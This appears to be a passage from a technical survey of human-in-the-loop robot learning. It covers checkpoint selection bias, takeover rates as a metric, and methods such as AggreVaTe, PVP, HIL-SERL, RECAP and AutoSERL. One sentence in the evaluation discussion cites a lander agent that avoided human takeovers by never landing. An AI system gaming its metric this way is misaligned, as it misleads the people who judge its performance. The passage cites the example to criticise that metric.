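Training produces many versions of a policy, called checkpoints. Peng and colleagues ran each checkpoint several times without human help and reported the result of the best one. Cai and colleagues did this for five training runs and averaged the best result from each.

This procedure needs a task score, and it overstates the result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 75%, and each gets 50 test runs. Their measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 84% on average. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of test runs and reporting its success rate on another would remove this bias. Comparisons between methods suffer less because every method benefits, but a method whose performance swings widely during training benefits more.

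A user without an automatic score could fix the length of training in advance and keep the last policy. They could also follow DAgger's rule and keep the policy that agrees most with the expert, but that takes more labels.

A human-gated method already records the rate of takeovers, so measuring it takes no extra work. Peng and colleagues name fewer takeovers as one of their two aims. But the rate also falls when the supervisor gets tired or more lenient, and Pronovost and colleagues' lander avoided takeovers by never landing. Success during supervised runs is also misleading, because the human may have rescued the attempt. *ReF-HIL*, a September 2026 method for robot arms, therefore tests its final policies separately, without human intervention.

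The most reliable option is probably to have someone watch a few dozen unassisted runs of each candidate policy and count the successes. This count is also a task signal, but a person who can recognise a properly folded shirt can supply it without writing a formula that defines one.

The same problem applies to settings such as how far ahead PPL predicts or how long a window EIL uses before a takeover. If a designer tries several values and keeps the one with the highest success rate, the task score has helped train the policy, even though no update used it.

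### Weighting mistakes by what they cost

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert alike. Ross and Bagnell changed this in 2014 with AggreVaTe, which uses the task's cost openly. To collect one training example, AggreVaTe does the following:

1. The current policy drives up to a randomly chosen step.
2. The system tries out some action a in the state s it has reached.
3. The expert drives from the next step to the end of the run.
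4. The system adds up the cost from the chosen step onward and stores the total with s and a.

This total estimates the expert's *cost-to-go*, the cost still to come if the expert finishes the run. The policy then learns to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

Suppose the chosen step is step 5 of the ten-step drive, and each bad step has a cost of 1. On an open road, drifting for one more step might lead to a total cost of 2, because the expert soon steers the car back into its lane. Beside a cliff, it might lead to a total cost of 6, because all six remaining steps are bad. If steering back leads to a total cost of 1 in both places, drifting adds 1 on the road and 5 beside the cliff. DAgger would record the same label, "steer back", in both places. A learner that cannot avoid both mistakes would do better to avoid the one beside the cliff.

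AggreVaTe can also improve on its expert. If another action followed by the expert's driving would earn more reward than the expert's own choice, training favours that action. However, AggreVaTe scores every action by how well the expert could continue from there, so it gives a low score to a manoeuvre that only a better driver could follow up successfully.

The expert's job is harder than in DAgger in one respect, because the expert must finish runs after actions that may have been arbitrary. In the basic version, each run also yields the cost of only one action. Such runs are easy to repeat in a simulator, but few people would want to repeat them in a car.

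### Adding the simulator's reward to PVP

Several driving methods come from the same research group as PVP, and it is clearer for some than for others what signals the learner receives. Cai and colleagues describe EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization, 2021) as using a proxy cost or value to make human involvement less frequent. This description doesn't establish that EGPO is reward-free, since *Res-HIL* and GAINS penalise takeovers and still reward success.

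HACO's update does not appear to use the task reward, at least in Peng and colleagues' comparison. They specify which baselines have access to the simulator's reward and cost, and these are all ordinary or safety-constrained reinforcement learning methods. They list HACO separately, with HG-DAgger and IWR, among the methods that learn from human involvement.

For PVP itself, Peng and colleagues tested what happens when the update does include the simulator's reward.

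| | Without reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive: success | 85.7% | 75.5% |
| MetaDrive: crashes during training | 77 | 30 |
| MetaDrive: human steps | 14,600 | 12,800 |
| CARLA: success | 73% | 46.7% |
| CARLA: human steps | 6,600 | 4,400 |

Adding the reward lowered success in both simulators. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward may not match what people want, which is plausible because driving rewards are hard to write. In MetaDrive, however, the version with the reward crashed less than half as often during training as the version without it.

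The evidence is thin, however. The results with the reward are reported without a spread, so they appear to come from one run each. In CARLA, the run with the reward also had a third fewer human steps to learn from.

Another possible explanation for the drop in PVP's performance is that its targets and the reward were on different scales. PVP's targets are +1 and −1, but a car that earns one point per metre and covers one metre per step would collect a discounted total of about 63 points over 100 steps. The same Q-function would have to be close to 1 to fit the human's corrections and close to 63 to fit the reward. Unless the reward was scaled down a great deal, the two parts of the loss would conflict. *Q-OIL* avoids a related conflict by using a second Q-function. The drop may therefore reflect how this experiment combined the two signals more than whether a reward is useful.

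The same study also tested reinforcement learning from the reward alone, without a human. TD3, the algorithm PVP builds on, succeeded 70% of the time in MetaDrive after a million steps, 25 times as many as PVP used, and crashed about 1,740 times during training. SAC, the best of the reinforcement learning baselines, reached 82%, with large differences between runs. In CARLA, TD3 and another standard algorithm, PPO, never completed the task. In these tests, human takeovers evidently helped the agent learn much more than the reward did.

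### A success detector and human corrections: HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms using both human takeovers and a reward for success.

The reward comes from a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete, and it is positive for completion and zero otherwise. To collect training data, an operator steers the robot for about five minutes and records roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate. Because the learner might find images that the classifier gets wrong, the team adds examples of any errors they notice to the training data. Tasks that involve grasping also carry a small penalty for using the gripper needlessly.

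The human first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or into trouble. The system puts demonstrations in one data store, the robot's own steps in another, and corrections in both. Each training batch draws half its samples from each store, so the human's actions carry extra weight, much as in IWR and PVP. The system uses RLPD, as RLIF does, to train the policy to maximise a Q-function that predicts success, so the policy does not have to copy the human's actions.

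Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections. If the human repeatedly takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the learner overestimates the value of the states before the takeover. PVP can likewise overestimate the value of the drift in the ten-step drive.

The main comparison tests HIL-SERL on twelve tasks, including inserting a memory card and assembling parts of a shelf. It succeeded in all 100 test trials on each task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. On ten of the tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar amount of human correction, and its success rate averaged 54%. The paper's average of 49.7% also includes the other two tasks, where the baseline was plain behaviour cloning.

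HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.6 seconds on those ten tasks, compared with 10.2 for HG-DAgger's. This is because discounting makes a reward count for more the sooner it arrives, so training favours quicker solutions. HG-DAgger's training doesn't favour moving faster than the person it copies, and people who steer a robot arm with a 3D mouse tend to be slow. Luo, Xu and colleagues call the speeds superhuman, but their main table gives times only for the two trained policies, not for the operators.

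They also removed the human's contribution step by step on three tasks.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HG-DAgger or cloning, no reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward alone achieved nothing, because a robot moving at random almost never completes such a task and receives the reward. On the dashboard task, even ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not help without corrections. Flipping needed no corrections, and the whole improvement over cloning came from the reward. Increasing the number of cloned demonstrations from 20 to 200 barely changed the success rate on flipping, which was 47% with 20 and 46% with 200.

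### Labels for whole attempts: RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for each task. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence apply a similar combination to a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They call their method RECAP.

Here the task reward comes from a person, who judges whether each attempt succeeded. Every step of an attempt gets a reward of −1, and a failed attempt gets a large additional penalty at the end. The value of a state is then minus the number of steps left until success, or a very low number if failure is likely. A second network learns to predict this value from the images and the instruction.

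RECAP uses the predictions to judge each stretch of movement by its *advantage*, which is the reward during the stretch plus the change in value. Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps to fold a shirt, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 + (−80 + 100) = 10, since the robot got 20 steps closer to the goal in 10 steps. If the prediction were still 100, the advantage would be −10.

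Movements whose advantage is above a threshold get the tag "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains by imitation on both groups, with the tag as part of its input. When deployed, it always receives the positive tag, so it produces the kind of movement that had that tag in training.

Human corrections get the positive tag regardless of their advantage. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always correct well, an assumption also used in HG-DAgger. For the robot's own steps, the tag can identify the bad ones, which methods based on takeover timing can only estimate. In the ten-step drive, the predicted value would ideally start to fall at step 4, so the drift would get the negative tag without any assumption about how quickly the human reacted.

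The method requires a lot of human work. People demonstrate the task, supervise some of the attempts, judge every attempt and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would be enough. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, the quality of corrections varies even among skilled operators, and a correction can hardly teach a robot to do the same thing slightly faster.

Their results support the last point. In making espresso and folding varied laundry, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections, and completions per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. In another test without corrections, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a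 position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

It is less clear how much the corrections add. Each round of box assembly used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections. Completions per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. But the paper's comparisons do not include a policy that imitated the same corrections without the reward, or one trained on the box task without corrections.

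A reward suits these tasks better than it suits driving, for two reasons. First, a person or a classifier can easily tell whether a plug is in its socket, so the reward is fairly unambiguous, whereas MetaDrive's reward has to weigh speed against collisions. Second, operators are clumsier with a remote-controlled arm than with a steering wheel, so there is more room to improve on their performance.

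### Replacing the human who corrects

If a reward determines which behaviour the policy keeps, the corrections only have to bring the robot to places where it can succeed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the human's takeovers with fixed geometric rules. Their system, AutoSERL, records one demonstration and then intervenes in two situations:

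- The robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstrated path. The system moves it to the nearest point there, unless that would mean going backwards.
- The robot makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps while it is close to the object. The system moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system permanently stops intervening, because the demonstration may not show the best way to do the task and further corrections would keep the policy following it.

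SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, uses demonstrations and a reward but no corrections. Starting with 20 demonstrations and trained for as long as AutoSERL, it completed 20 of 50 test attempts at inserting a USB plug, 6 of 50 at hanging up a correction tape, and none at inserting a power plug or hanging up a hanger or a spoon. AutoSERL completed all 50 attempts at each task. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL also reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL did with a human making the corrections.

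Objects always started in the same place in these comparisons, which suits a method that follows one recorded path. AutoSERL also needs a person to mark two points on that path beforehand. It automates the expert's corrections, but a person still supplies the reward by labeling each attempt as a success or a failure. RLIF set out to do the reverse, keeping the expert's corrections and removing the need for a task reward.
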